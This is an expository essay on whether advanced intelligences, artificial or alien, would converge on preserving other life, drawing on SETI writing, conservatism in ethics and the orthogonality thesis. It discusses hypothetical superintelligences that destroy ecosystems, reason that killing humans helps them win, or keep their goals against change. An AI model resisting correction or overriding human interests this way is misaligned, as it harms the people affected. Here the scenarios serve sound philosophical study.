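# Would advanced intelligences converge on sustainability and preservation as ethical goals?

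## The convergence claim and the arguments for it

The convergence claim is that advanced intelligences will come to live sustainably and to preserve other life, whatever their origins. An "advanced intelligence" here is any mind or civilisation, artificial or extraterrestrial, that is far better than present humans at achieving its goals. "Convergence" means that minds with different origins arrive at the same value or behaviour as they become more capable. Writers on extraterrestrial life have made versions of the claim since the 1970s, usually while guessing how an alien civilisation would treat the Earth. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether it applies to machines.

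An alien fleet that reached the solar system could break up the Earth for metal, or study it from orbit and move on, and people would have no say. If people built an artificial superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in almost every field, it might end up running most of the world's mines, factories and power stations. It could then cover the continents with solar panels and computing hardware until little was left alive, or it could leave most of the planet alone. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, treats the two situations as almost perfectly analogous. He imagines alien ships due in 2040 whose crews have intercepted all of humanity's broadcasts, and asks how they, and then a superintelligence, would regard people.

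The analogy is imperfect because aliens would have evolved separately, whereas AI companies train their systems on human writing. Some arguments therefore apply to only one of the two cases. For example, Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, holds that large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots) absorb human values along with human knowledge. If he is right, that is some reason to expect humane behaviour from an AI trained this way, but no reason to expect it from the alien fleet. The convergence claim is instead about how capability itself affects a mind.

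### Goals, intelligence and an empty sky

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. An AI whose final goal is to prove theorems would want electricity as an instrumental goal. It might also want a forest if the forest feeds the rivers that cool its computers. It would then protect the forest well, but only until it found a better coolant.

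Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. This is thinner than the everyday sense, in which calling somebody intelligent half-suggests that they are wise. The definition alone leaves room for a mind that is superb at getting what it wants and wants something dreadful. (The orthogonality thesis, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) puts roughly as there being no intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals, is the claim that almost nothing else rules such a mind out either.)

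An extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI) is a technological civilisation that arose somewhere other than Earth, and SETI is the search for one, mostly by listening for radio signals. Nobody has found one. A ship moving at one per cent of the speed of light would cross the Milky Way in about ten million years, and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so a single civilisation that started early and kept expanding could have settled all of it by now. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why the galaxy nevertheless appears empty. Gleiser, in *The Dawn of a Mindful Universe*, traces it to a lunch the physicist Enrico Fermi had with colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950.

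Restraint could explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations, since those that lived modestly, or kept away from inhabited worlds on principle, would be hard to see. In the late 1970s, the astronomer Carl Sagan wondered in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* about "a galactic ethic of noninterference" and suggested that mature civilisations may not wish to pollute the cosmos. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum later proposed a related idea, the Sustainability Solution, according to which rapid expansion cannot last and so leaves nothing for astronomers to find.

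SETI writers also had an arithmetical reason to care about the character of aliens. The astronomer Frank Drake's equation estimates the number of technological civilisations in the galaxy at any one time:

N = R × P × n(e) × f(l) × f(i) × f(c) × L

R is the number of suitable stars that form each year, and L is the number of years an average civilisation lasts. The factors in between narrow the stars down to those that produce a civilisation: the fraction with planets, the number of habitable planets per star, and the fractions of those planets on which life, intelligence and technology appear. The futurist and novelist David Brin, writing in Cato Unbound, puts R at about one. Sagan and his colleagues guessed that N was about a million. If one suitable star forms each year, and even if every such star produces a civilisation, a million civilisations can exist at once only if they last at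 least a million years on average. So anyone who expected a crowded galaxy had to assume that civilisations last a long time, and it was natural to ask what sort of creature could survive that long.

### All, most or some

People state the claim at different strengths, sometimes within one document. The *Cosmic Stewardship Argument*, a short text on the philosophy repository PhilArchive, begins its premises by calling advanced intelligences "likely" to have ethical frameworks that put sustainability and preservation first, but its abstract says that superior beings "would inherently align" with stewardship. The abstract's claim is stronger because it seems to allow no exceptions.

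The strongest version of the claim is that all advanced minds must converge, because something about being advanced makes any other outcome impossible or unstable. A single counterexample would refute it. Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) takes a similar view. It describes every intelligence in the universe as passing through a predictable life cycle, much as embryos do, and discusses which convergences to predict for all advanced civilisations. A weaker version is that most advanced minds would converge. A few counterexamples would not refute this, but supporting it requires some estimate of the proportion that would converge. The weakest version is that some would, and it is hard to imagine anyone denying that. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a paper on the Fermi paradox, accepts roughly this version. It says ethical civilisations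 plausibly avoid interfering with living worlds, though they might still send probes to watch from airless bodies nearby.

The convergence claim can be made about some, most or all advanced intelligences, and how strong it needs to be depends on its use. Even if some civilisations value preservation, one that reaches Earth may not be among them. People who expect to face exactly one superintelligence need the claim to hold for all of them, or nearly all. Even "most" is not enough to fully explain the Fermi paradox, because a single expansionist civilisation with enough time could spread far enough for us to see it.

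Advanced intelligences might converge in behaviour, so that they all leave living planets alone, or in final values, so that they all care about living planets. John Smart's "transcension hypothesis" shows how they could converge in behaviour without caring about living planets for their own sake. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the hypothesis. Smart expects all sufficiently advanced civilisations to turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computation, and to refrain from broadcasting to younger ones. One-way messages would push the receivers to develop alike, and so destroy a diversity that helps intelligence to grow. An outside observer would see a universal policy of non-interference and might well take it for kindness. But on this reasoning civilisations protect diversity because it is useful for intelligence, and they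 would lose this reason to protect it if it stopped being useful.

### The general argument

The *Cosmic Stewardship Argument* lists as its first premise more or less the thing a doubter would want proved, so the reasons have to come from elsewhere. Most of the arguments that people actually give fit one pattern:

1. Advanced minds share some feature, and they share it because they are advanced.
2. That feature leads a mind to restrain itself, by limiting what it consumes and destroys.
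3. The restraint extends to others, beyond the mind's own kind and its own home.
4. The restraint outlasts the growth of the mind's power, even past the point where nobody could resist it.

If all four hold, advanced minds live sustainably and preserve other life.

The step from restraint at home to restraint towards others needs its own premise because a civilisation could manage its own fisheries perfectly for a million years and still strip every other ocean it found. The argument also needs the premise about power because much of the restraint on Earth depends on others being able to retaliate. It also matters whether each premise holds for all minds or only most, since premises that each hold for most minds can lead to a conclusion that holds for only a minority. If each of the four premises holds for 80 per cent of the minds that satisfy the earlier ones, the conclusion holds for about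 41 per cent of minds (0.8⁴).

Lemarchand (2008), in *Counting on Beauty*, an essay on how to compose interstellar messages, comes close to making the whole argument. He holds that superior technology combined with inferior morals is "dynamically unstable". Such a civilisation destroys itself within the lifetime he tentatively assigns to advanced societies, 100,000 to a million years, so any civilisation old enough to converse across interstellar distances must have become socially responsible. This supplies the shared feature and the restraint that the argument needs. He then asks whether individuals who have learned to live peacefully with one another might extend the same benevolence to other planets. He expects a "galactic quarantine", in which advanced civilisations avoid interfering with less advanced ones and give young ones very little science, for fear that they would use it to destroy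 themselves. He says less about why the restraint should last as a civilisation's power grows, suggesting only that surviving the threat of extinction teaches lasting lessons about respect for others.

Lemarchand's shared feature is long survival. Other writers put something else in its place, and the main candidates are these:

- Moral insight: a mind that reasons better than humans will discover what is right, much as it discovers what is true in mathematics, and will act accordingly.
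- Long survival: civilisations that fight or consume without limit destroy themselves, so the very old ones are the restrained ones.
- Prudence: a mind that plans over immense periods will avoid using up or wrecking things it may need later.
- Curiosity: a mind that wants to understand the universe will keep living worlds intact, because they hold information that it could not easily get anywhere else.
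- Expected reciprocity: a mind that may one day meet something stronger will treat weaker beings as it hopes to be treated.

The argument from moral insight, if it works, implies that advanced intelligences would converge on the same final values. The arguments from prudence and expected reciprocity support only similar behaviour, at least at first. Curiosity is a little hard to classify, since a mind could value knowledge for its own sake and still value the living world only as a source of it. The argument from long survival could support either kind of convergence, because careful civilisations would outlast reckless ones whatever their reasons for being careful.

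### Who has made the claim

The SETI writers of the 1970s reasoned mostly from survival. Sagan and Drake, in Scientific American's *The Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, had little doubt that more advanced civilisations existed. An essay on Edge describes talking with Sagan about beings "wiser because they had outlived the dangers of premature self-destruction". Brin, a critic of these arguments, reports in Cato Unbound that Sagan thought humanity must grow up or annihilate itself, and that any other species that did not cure itself of aggression would also wipe itself out. According to Brin, Soviet writers reached a similar conclusion from doctrine, which held that any advanced civilisation would automatically be altruistic and socialist. Later Russian and European researchers dropped the claim about socialism but still held that advanced civilisations would be harmless.

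Not everybody at the time was so trusting. The report *Possibility of Intelligent Life Elsewhere in the Universe* (1977) counts "survival itself" among the possible benefits of contact, but also warns that the senders might transmit kindly messages while meaning harm. Sagan, too, offered his galactic ethic as only one item in a very long list of "perhapses", few of which he thought anyone could evaluate.

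Allen Tough, a futurist at the University of Toronto, went further, writing in *What Role Will Extraterrestrials Play In Humanity's Future?* that the help advanced species want to give young civilisations is "probably quite significant" and that some of these species may already be watching unobtrusively. He also gives a version of the survival argument in *An Extraordinary Event*, where he supposes that some civilisations fail once they discover nuclear weapons, while others learn to cope and may now be millions of years ahead of humanity. Vakoch later edited a book on evolution and ethics in the cosmos, *Extraterrestrial Altruism*. Steven Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, asked in Scientific American's *Astroethics and Cosmocentrism* whether there might be a universal Golden Rule or a universal reverence for life, and left the question open.

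Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has argued that a curious AI trying to understand the universe would find humanity too interesting to destroy. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) is closer to the stewardship claim. According to that paper, there is no good reason to think a superintelligence would keep conventional human values, since it would be able and willing to improve them into values for a "Sustainable Symbiotic Society" in which humans may no longer be the only species at the top of the intelligence hierarchy. In the paper's account, harmony depends on humans as well as on the AI's capability. There are good reasons to expect it if humans help design the new values and adapt to them, but there is no guarantee of it otherwise.

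The idea of AI as a protector also appears in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. In six chains, from five speakers, superintelligent AI solves threats to humanity's existence. In four more, from four speakers, AI carries Earth's life to other worlds. These chains are mostly about what an AI could do, but a convergence argument also has to give reasons to think it would want to.

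Some writers consider whether greater intelligence would bring better ethics. *Alien Axiology*, a forum post, calls it "abject hand-waving" to imagine aliens who surpass humans in every way except ethics. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is more cautious and thinks it possible that an AI would come to share human morals without being forced to, either because there are moral truths for it to find or because morality evolves convergently. Van Belle lists principles that a superintelligence might hold, including reciprocity and a kind of insurance, but does not assume that morality rises with intelligence.

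The most ambitious recent proposal comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggests that the preferences of a "cosmic host" may amount to norms that humans and their AIs should follow. The host is whatever entity or set of entities has preferences that dominate at the scale of the whole cosmos. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom gives reasons to think that advanced civilisations are numerous, for instance that the universe may be infinite or one of very many. The post *What can we say about the cosmic host* sets out the further assumptions the argument needs, each resting on the ones before. Rationality has to be a useful way of thinking about such minds. Some of the civilisations must be able to coordinate at scale and must have stable preferences about the cosmos at large. Some of those preferences must give humans a moral or prudential reason to comply, and a superintelligence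 must be able to find out what they are. Bostrom says little about the content of the norms. The post's guess at one is that if simple life turns up elsewhere in the solar system, the moons that carry it should be left uncontaminated and uncolonised.

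## What sustainability and preservation mean

People who claim that advanced intelligences would converge on sustainability and preservation tend to mention the two together, but a mind can have either goal without the other. The guess that Bostrom's cosmic host would want living moons left alone, for example, is about preservation. A civilisation could follow that rule while using up everything on its own planet, and another could live sustainably on its own planet and have no view about moons. Both words are also vague enough that two people can agree with the convergence claim and mean quite different things.

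### Sustained for whom, and for how long

A way of living is sustainable over a stated period if it can continue for that period without exhausting what it depends on. Sustainability in this sense is not inherently a matter of ethics. *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence* (Owe and Baum, 2021) gives the example of sprinters, who run at an unsustainable speed and do nothing wrong. The paper traces the word to German forestry, particularly to a 1713 treatise by Hans Carl von Carlowitz on how to keep taking timber from a forest without running out.

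The best-known modern definition of sustainability comes from the 1987 Brundtland Report, which describes sustainable development as development that meets present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations" to meet theirs. This leaves open what to sustain, for whom, for how long, and how much else to give up for it.

It is not obvious what should be sustained. Halsband's *Sustainable AI and Intergenerational Justice* (2022) warns that sustainability is not the same as lower environmental impact, and Owe and Baum point out that many kinds of air and water pollution clear too quickly to make much difference to later generations. A civilisation can therefore produce a lot of this short-lived pollution and still be sustainable.

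In the Brundtland Report, sustainability is for the benefit of people. Owe and Baum reviewed 82 publications on AI and sustainability and found that 56 valued only humans for their own sake, 10 also valued other species, ecosystems or the planet, and 16 were too vague to classify. Seventy-four gave no time scale, and none specified how much effort sustainability deserved.

Vagueness about how long something must be sustained matters more for a mind that might last a million years than for a government facing an election. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in roughly a billion years, so a civilisation here could last a million years without leaving, but not ten billion. Owe and Baum conclude that sustainability in the very long run requires some settlement of space. They would prefer a more ambitious goal, because a society could meet the Brundtland standard forever while living at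 bare subsistence. If the aim is to make the future as good as possible, they argue, expansion should come sooner and on a larger scale, to fill the universe with whatever is valuable for its own sake. A civilisation that cared about the far future might therefore live quietly and use little, or it might spread throughout the universe.

Environmental economists also disagree about which losses a society may offset with gains elsewhere. Weak sustainability requires only that the total value of a society's capital does not fall, counting natural capital such as forests, soils and fisheries together with machines, buildings and knowledge. A country may therefore cut down a forest worth ten billion dollars if it builds schools worth ten billion. Strong sustainability also requires that natural capital, or at least certain critical parts of it, does not fall, because nothing else can replace it.

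Part of the usual case for the strong conception is that no machine can do the work of an ozone layer or a billion wild bees, but this reflects the limits of present engineering. A much better engineer could replace more of nature's services and would then have less of nature to protect on these grounds. The remaining objection to replacing nature would be that a forest matters regardless of what it does for anyone, which is no longer an argument about sustaining a way of life.

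### Useful forests and other people's forests

Conservation means protecting something because it is useful to the protector, and preservation means protecting it for its own sake. Everyday usage is looser, and the philosophers who defend "conservatism" about valuable things mostly have preservation in mind. Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, describes both kinds of reason for leaving another planet as it is. An undisturbed planet is a good object of scientific study, and colonists would permanently end billions of years of isolation. The philosopher Holmes Rolston holds that people ought to preserve "projects of formed integrity, wherever found", including lifeless ones. A planetary scientist who valued Mars only for research could campaign alongside a follower of Rolston for decades to keep settlers away. Once everything worth knowing about Mars had been learned, the scientist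 would no longer have a reason to object, but the follower of Rolston would. A cautious scientist might object for a little longer in case some new use turned up, and economists call the value of keeping that possibility open option value.

Preserving one's own things is also much easier than preserving someone else's. In *Greening the Universe*, Owe (2022) takes an ecocentrist view, in which ecosystems and other natural wholes have value of their own, and she wants people to carry the whole living world into space rather than just themselves. Yet she holds that where terrestrial and extraterrestrial nature conflict, people should put terrestrial nature first, because their primary obligation is to the story of life from Earth. An alien that reasoned the same way would put its own planet's nature ahead of Earth's.

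### Two accounts of why anyone preserves things

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) argues that people have a reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with a better one. He calls this a bias in favour of retaining what is of value. Suppose a sculptor could melt down a bronze that scores 100 for beauty and cast one that scores 101. Anybody who cares only about the total should make the replacement. According to Cohen, that person treats the old statue as a mere container for beauty, when the statue itself was worth caring about. He also defends the bias on the grounds that a thing can matter because of its special relation to a particular person, and that people should accept some things as given. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, quotes him as calling an "attitude of universal mastery over everything" repugnant and,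 at the limit, insane. Cohen was writing about people, but the remark would apply better to a superintelligence than to any living person.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, objects that even if people should care about the statue and not just its beauty, it does not follow that a swap would be wrong. Quigley illustrates this with a painter who wants to make particular paintings, not to maximise the amount of good art in the world. She doesn't much care about preserving good art either, and might even destroy one of her own canvases to make another that she knows will be worse.

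Cohen's principle also seems to protect too much. Nebel argues that nobody has a reason to keep a sandcastle forever, or to cling to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. Suppose scholars had only a medieval fake of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* and could trade it for the original. Cohen's principle would give them a reason to keep the fake and no reason to recover the original.

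Cohen declines to say how much the bias should count against other considerations, a refusal that *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) partly disputes. The bias's weight matters to the convergence claim because a reason strong enough to save a statue from a one per cent improvement might not stop a civilisation that expected to replace the Earth with something it judged a million times better.

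It is also unclear why a non-human mind would have the bias. Cohen says that everyone who is sane has it to some degree. Quigley agrees that nearly everybody shows some loyalty to what they already have. He says this is because people become attached to the things that make up their lives, and breaking an attachment hurts. He thinks some of this disposition is worth keeping, because people who never stop looking for improvements may be less happy than people who are content with what they have. This is a sensible defence of the bias in creatures that form attachments, but it gives no reason to expect the bias in a mind that forms none. *Warrants to conserve* (2021), a reply to Cohen, would suit the convergence claim better. It proposes that certain properties of a thing directly warrant conserving it, with no bias towards the status quo. If so, a mind without attachments would also have reason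 to conserve the thing, though it might not notice the reason or care about it.

In *The Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2012) starts from what it is to value something. He asks his audience to suppose that they will live out a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would feel what he calls, with deliberate understatement, "profound dismay". Few would be indifferent because they would not be there to see it, and few would try to calculate whether the end of all joy outweighed the end of all suffering.

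He takes this as evidence of "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. On his account, people who value something believe it is valuable, and they also tend to have feelings about it, regard those feelings as deserved, and treat facts about it as reasons to act. Someone can believe that opera is valuable without valuing it, and so feel nothing when the last opera house closes. But a person who claimed to value a friendship and did not mind whether it ended tomorrow would seem to misunderstand what valuing is.

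If Scheffler is right, every mind that values anything wants something preserved, but such minds could still disagree about what to preserve. A mind might want its own records to last, or its religion, or the sport of hunting intelligent prey. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Scheffler (2018) traces much of our concern for later human beings to attachments we already have, rather than to a duty to promote the good. This plausibly explains why a civilisation would look after its own descendants, but it gives that civilisation no reason to look after ours.

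Extending the argument from people to every mind is also less certain than it looks. Scheffler explicitly does not claim that all humans share the attitudes he describes. An AI might pursue goals without having feelings about anything. It would then not value things in his sense, and nothing about preservation would follow. According to Nebel, Scheffler later adds that valuing something requires attachment to it, and that attachment requires acquaintance. Nebel objects that we surely have reason to spare remote planets and wildernesses that nobody has ever visited. But the requirement may well be right about how minds come to care. If so, aliens would arrive with no attachment to the Earth beyond what they had formed from our broadcasts. An AI trained on human writing would at least have had the opportunity to form such an attachment.

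Shiffrin (2013), in *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?*, interprets the asteroid case differently. She thinks people are dismayed more by the loss of the human practice of valuing things than by the loss of the things themselves. Human beings are part of that practice, but an advanced civilisation that wanted valuing to continue somewhere could achieve this by staying alive, without preserving humans.

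### Hard cases

A mind that wants only paperclips is a standard example of great intelligence serving a trivial goal. Suppose it builds a factory to run for a trillion years. It recycles its scrap, keeps its energy use within what nearby stars supply, and moves away before the Sun damages its surroundings. Baum estimates that stars will keep shining for about 10¹⁴ years, a hundred times as long as the factory needs, so the schedule isn't absurd. The factory is sustainable, so the claim that advanced minds live sustainably could be true of a universe that contains nothing but paperclips.

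The factory is also a difficulty for Scheffler's view. Its owner wants a great many paperclips but does not want to keep any particular one, and would melt down any paperclip whose wire could make two. Nebel draws a similar distinction for pleasures, where people may want a kind of pleasure to continue without wanting any one sensation to. So the claim that every mind wants something preserved is defensible only if that something can be a kind or a total, and a mind that preserves a total may destroy every individual thing that contributes to it.

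A civilisation might farm other species, perhaps including us, while keeping the herds healthy, breeding from the best stock, and never killing more in a year than the herds replace. The farm would be sustainable in Carlowitz's sense, and the species might even be safer and more numerous than they were in the wild. *The ethics of sustainable AI* (2023) argues that human-centred accounts of sustainability fall short, and instead takes a sentientist approach, which gives moral weight to whatever can feel. On that approach, the farm fails because of what happens to the individual animals. The farmers might value the species for its own sake and still eat its members. Anyone who hopes that advanced intelligences will preserve life therefore needs to specify whether they mean species or individual creatures.

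Suppose machines make a perfect digital record of a forest, down to every leaf and beetle, before they destroy it for timber. A mind that wanted only the information would lose nothing, which is a problem for anyone who relies on curiosity to keep living worlds intact. Cohen would plainly see a loss, because the forest was an existing valuable thing and the record is a different thing. A maximiser of value could partly agree with him. *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that people who judge acts by their consequences can count historical significance as a source of value in its own right. The record would lack that significance, because the history happened in the forest. The beetles would also be dead, though if the machines ran the record as a living simulation, it would be less clear what had been lost, and the answer would depend on whether simulated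 beetles are alive in whatever sense matters.

A reserve could also fail its inhabitants by preventing them from changing. Guardians who loved humanity exactly as they found it might stop new languages from forming and inventions from spreading, and reverse any changes in the gene pool. Owe rejects this sort of aim even for nature, arguing that nature has no status quo to preserve. Baum finds a related objection to Rolston compelling, namely that people are part of nature, so there is no clear baseline state to preserve.

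Nebel's proposal handles the reserve better than Cohen's does. He suggests that if a thing is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when, and because, its preservation is good for it. On this view, the guardians go wrong because being stuck is bad for people and for cultures. The view also gives us no reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, since lasting forever does it no good. But we still have to decide which things are worth caring about. Nebel's example is the Nazi Party, which can fare well or badly but which nobody has reason to preserve for its own sake. An alien might agree with him about preservation in general and still think that very few things are worth caring about for their own sake.

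The last case is the universe itself. Suppose that the usable energy within a civilisation's reach is a finite amount E, and that the civilisation needs at least c each year. It can then last at most E/c years, so no steady way of living is sustainable for ever. (It could last indefinitely by halving its energy use every century, since the total would never exceed twice what it used in the first century, but only if it could survive on almost no energy.) In such a universe, all living things draw on the same finite supply. By Baum's figures, the Earth catches about one two-billionth of the Sun's radiation, and nearly all the rest escapes into space. A mind that wanted above all to last might make its civilisation about as sustainable as possible by putting out stars to save their fuel, including the stars that warm living planets.

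So the version of the claim worth arguing about leaves out sustainability and says only that advanced minds would preserve life and culture other than their own, for their own sake. Preserving has to mean letting living creatures go on with their lives, and letting them and their cultures change. Otherwise farms, archives and reserves would all count as preservation. A civilisation could meet this standard while wasting thousands of lifeless solar systems. But it would have to treat our continued existence as more than a mild preference to set aside whenever it found a better use for the planet.

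## Does intelligence constrain final goals?

Advanced minds would all preserve other life for its own sake only if becoming more capable led a mind to that final goal, whatever goals it started with. According to the orthogonality thesis, capability has no such effect, and almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The strength of this claim depends largely on what "can" means, and both defenders and critics of the thesis have sometimes been careless about that.

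### The thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis and gave it its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. He calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On this view, a mind with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. For example, a brilliant mind might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

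Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals, whether or not the goals make sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether he is irrational, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and an excellent planner can change the world just as much with absurd preferences as with sensible ones.

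Bostrom also warns against judging other minds by human ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds, however different the two may seem to us. He would not be surprised if an alien cared about food, injury and its own offspring, because evolution tends to produce creatures that care about them. An AI need not care about any of these things. Aliens may therefore have more in common with us than an AI does, but that would be because they evolved, not because they are intelligent.

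The thesis has exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong (2012), in *General purpose intelligence*, concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal is of feasible complexity and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. The first condition excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or five years to consult. The second excludes goals such as wanting to impress people who want the agent to be an idiot.

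These exceptions don't support the convergence claim. Turning living planets into paperclips is a simple goal, and its content doesn't depend on anyone's level of intelligence. If complexity is a problem for any goal, it is a bigger problem for preservation, which has to allow for change, than for paperclip-making. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI that counts grains of sand than one with human-like values.

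### A planner and a forest

The main argument for the thesis is that predicting a plan's results is a separate task from ranking them. Suppose a planner controls 100 hectares of forest. It can fell all the trees for 100 tonnes of timber, fell half for 60 tonnes because the loggers take the best trees first, or fell none.

| Plan | Forest left (hectares) | Timber (tonnes) | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
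| Fell everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Fell half | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| Fell nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A planner deciding how much of a forest to fell predicts the result of each possible plan and picks the one with the highest score. If it values timber, it scores plans by tonnes of wood and fells everything. If it values forest, it scores them by hectares left standing and fells nothing. If it values both, it might fell half. The planner has the same beliefs about forestry and searches the same way in all three cases. Only the scoring rule differs, and facts about trees don't determine which one to use.

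A more intelligent planner would be better at whatever it was already trying to do. It might discover a market for tree stumps if it valued timber, or a way to prevent fires if it valued forest, but neither discovery would give it a reason to change what it valued.

The planner can also value the forest for its own sake and still destroy it. If it counts each hectare left standing as worth *w* tonnes of timber, felling everything scores 100, felling half scores 60 + 50*w*, and felling nothing scores 100*w*. Felling half beats felling everything only if *w* is above 0.8, and felling nothing wins only if *w* is above 1.2. With *w* at 0.7, the planner fells the whole forest even though it values every hectare.

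The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. If he was right, the planner is a fair model of any mind in at least this respect. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a strong enough standing desire could outweigh them, or a mind could become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. A mind might even have nothing that corresponds to what we call beliefs and desires.

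### Possible, buildable, likely

A sceptic can fairly reply that the three rows of the table show only that search and score can vary independently in a very small program. Defenders of the thesis need to show that this is also true of minds that understand the world far better than we do. They might mean that such minds are possible, that somebody could build them, or that they are likely to come about, and each claim needs its own argument.

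Armstrong argues for possibility by asking what would follow if intelligent minds could not have some goal. Even a being that had this goal, with unlimited time and computing power, would fail to design a machine that pursued it efficiently in our universe. A human society that spent a million years on the project would fail too, and no kind of training or evolution could ever produce an efficient mind with that goal. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. They are especially hard to believe about a goal like felling forests, because human societies have already pursued it with some success.

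Whether anyone could build such a mind is a separate question. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal we choose. Armstrong begins with AIs of roughly human ability. He argues that if people could build them at all, they could probably give them any goal that some human has had, and humans have included saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. People also adopt new goals under threat. Someone held at gunpoint may work hard at almost anything the gunman asks without becoming less intelligent, and a designer could build both the gunman and the hostage into a single machine.

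For superhuman AI, Armstrong imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If somebody connects it to a human-level AI whose only goal is timber, the lesser AI can suggest plans, have the Oracle predict their results, and pick the plan that yields the most timber. Together they form a superintelligent planner whose only goal is timber. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence couldn't have such a goal must therefore also think that nobody could build an Oracle. That would be odd, because any superintelligence would have to predict the results of its own actions anyway.

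Armstrong also distinguishes convergence from what he calls incompleteness, the weaker claim that there are some goals no human-designed superintelligence could have. Incompleteness would be enough to refute the thesis, and he finds it more plausible than convergence. Convergence would require almost everyone who tried to build a superintelligence with their own goals to fail, even if they knew about the problem and did all they could to prevent it. He also asks why these failures should all lead to the same goals, since accidents and faulty engineering might just as well produce a wider range of goals than anyone intended.

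None of this tells us what advanced minds are likely to want. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for moving from "possible" to "likely", and argues that arguments for possibility have "virtually no bearing" on likelihood. It reports a poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to imply that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. A differently worded poll gave nearly the opposite result, and both samples were tiny. The mistake can arise when someone notices that few of the many possible goals are compatible with human life, and concludes that a superintelligence would almost certainly have one of the others. That would follow if minds got their goals at random, but neither evolution nor AI companies produce minds that way.

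The post lists several ways in which intelligence and decent motives might go together. Nearly all software engineers would prefer not to destroy the world, so if humane motives turn out to be about as easy to produce as any others, most powerful AIs will have them. But that would be the engineers' doing, so it would tell us nothing about aliens. Another suggestion, more closely tied to intelligence itself, is that perhaps no mind can model social behaviour well without having some real sense of social responsibility. According to the post, psychopaths are not a counterexample, because people's social instincts vary widely and nobody seems to lack them altogether. Even so, a mind could feel responsible towards its own society without caring about the forests on another planet.

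The post also distinguishes correlation from convergence. If intelligence only correlates with kindness, smarter minds would be kinder on average but could still differ widely, so a few superintelligences could have terrible motives. Convergence, as the post uses the word, means that motives become more predictable as intelligence rises.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that people who worry about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. Instrumental intelligence is skill at reaching goals that somebody has set. General intelligence is the broader human kind, which includes asking whether a task is worth doing. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, but they think a machine powerful enough to escape human control would need general intelligence, and the thesis would need substantial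 new arguments to cover that.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They also imagine a much improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays Go. People who fear such machines expect it to realise that it cannot win if somebody switches it off, and perhaps that killing everybody would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why its understanding would have that limit.

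Häggström (2021) replies, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, that the machine could think about its goals perfectly well but would need some standard to judge them by. He describes an AI that maximises paperclips and considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It has not changed its goal yet, so it judges each option by how many paperclips would result, and usually keeps its current goal. The forest planner would reason in the same way. If it valued timber and considered valuing forest instead, it would foresee that it would then fell no trees. By its present standard, changing its goal would score 0 and keeping it would score 100, so it would not change.

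Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to accept it. The Go machine can consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility. But if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false, and greater intelligence makes it harder to accept false thoughts, such as his example that the moon is made of green cheese.

This works well for a mind with one settled goal, but it seems to assume that advanced minds have one. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could not rise above its narrow outlook and see that preserving ecosystems was the better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to make paperclips, but something more like making them until it found a worthier goal. He admits that this is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals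 are possible. They might not be if there were moral truths that every sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and feel bound to act on.

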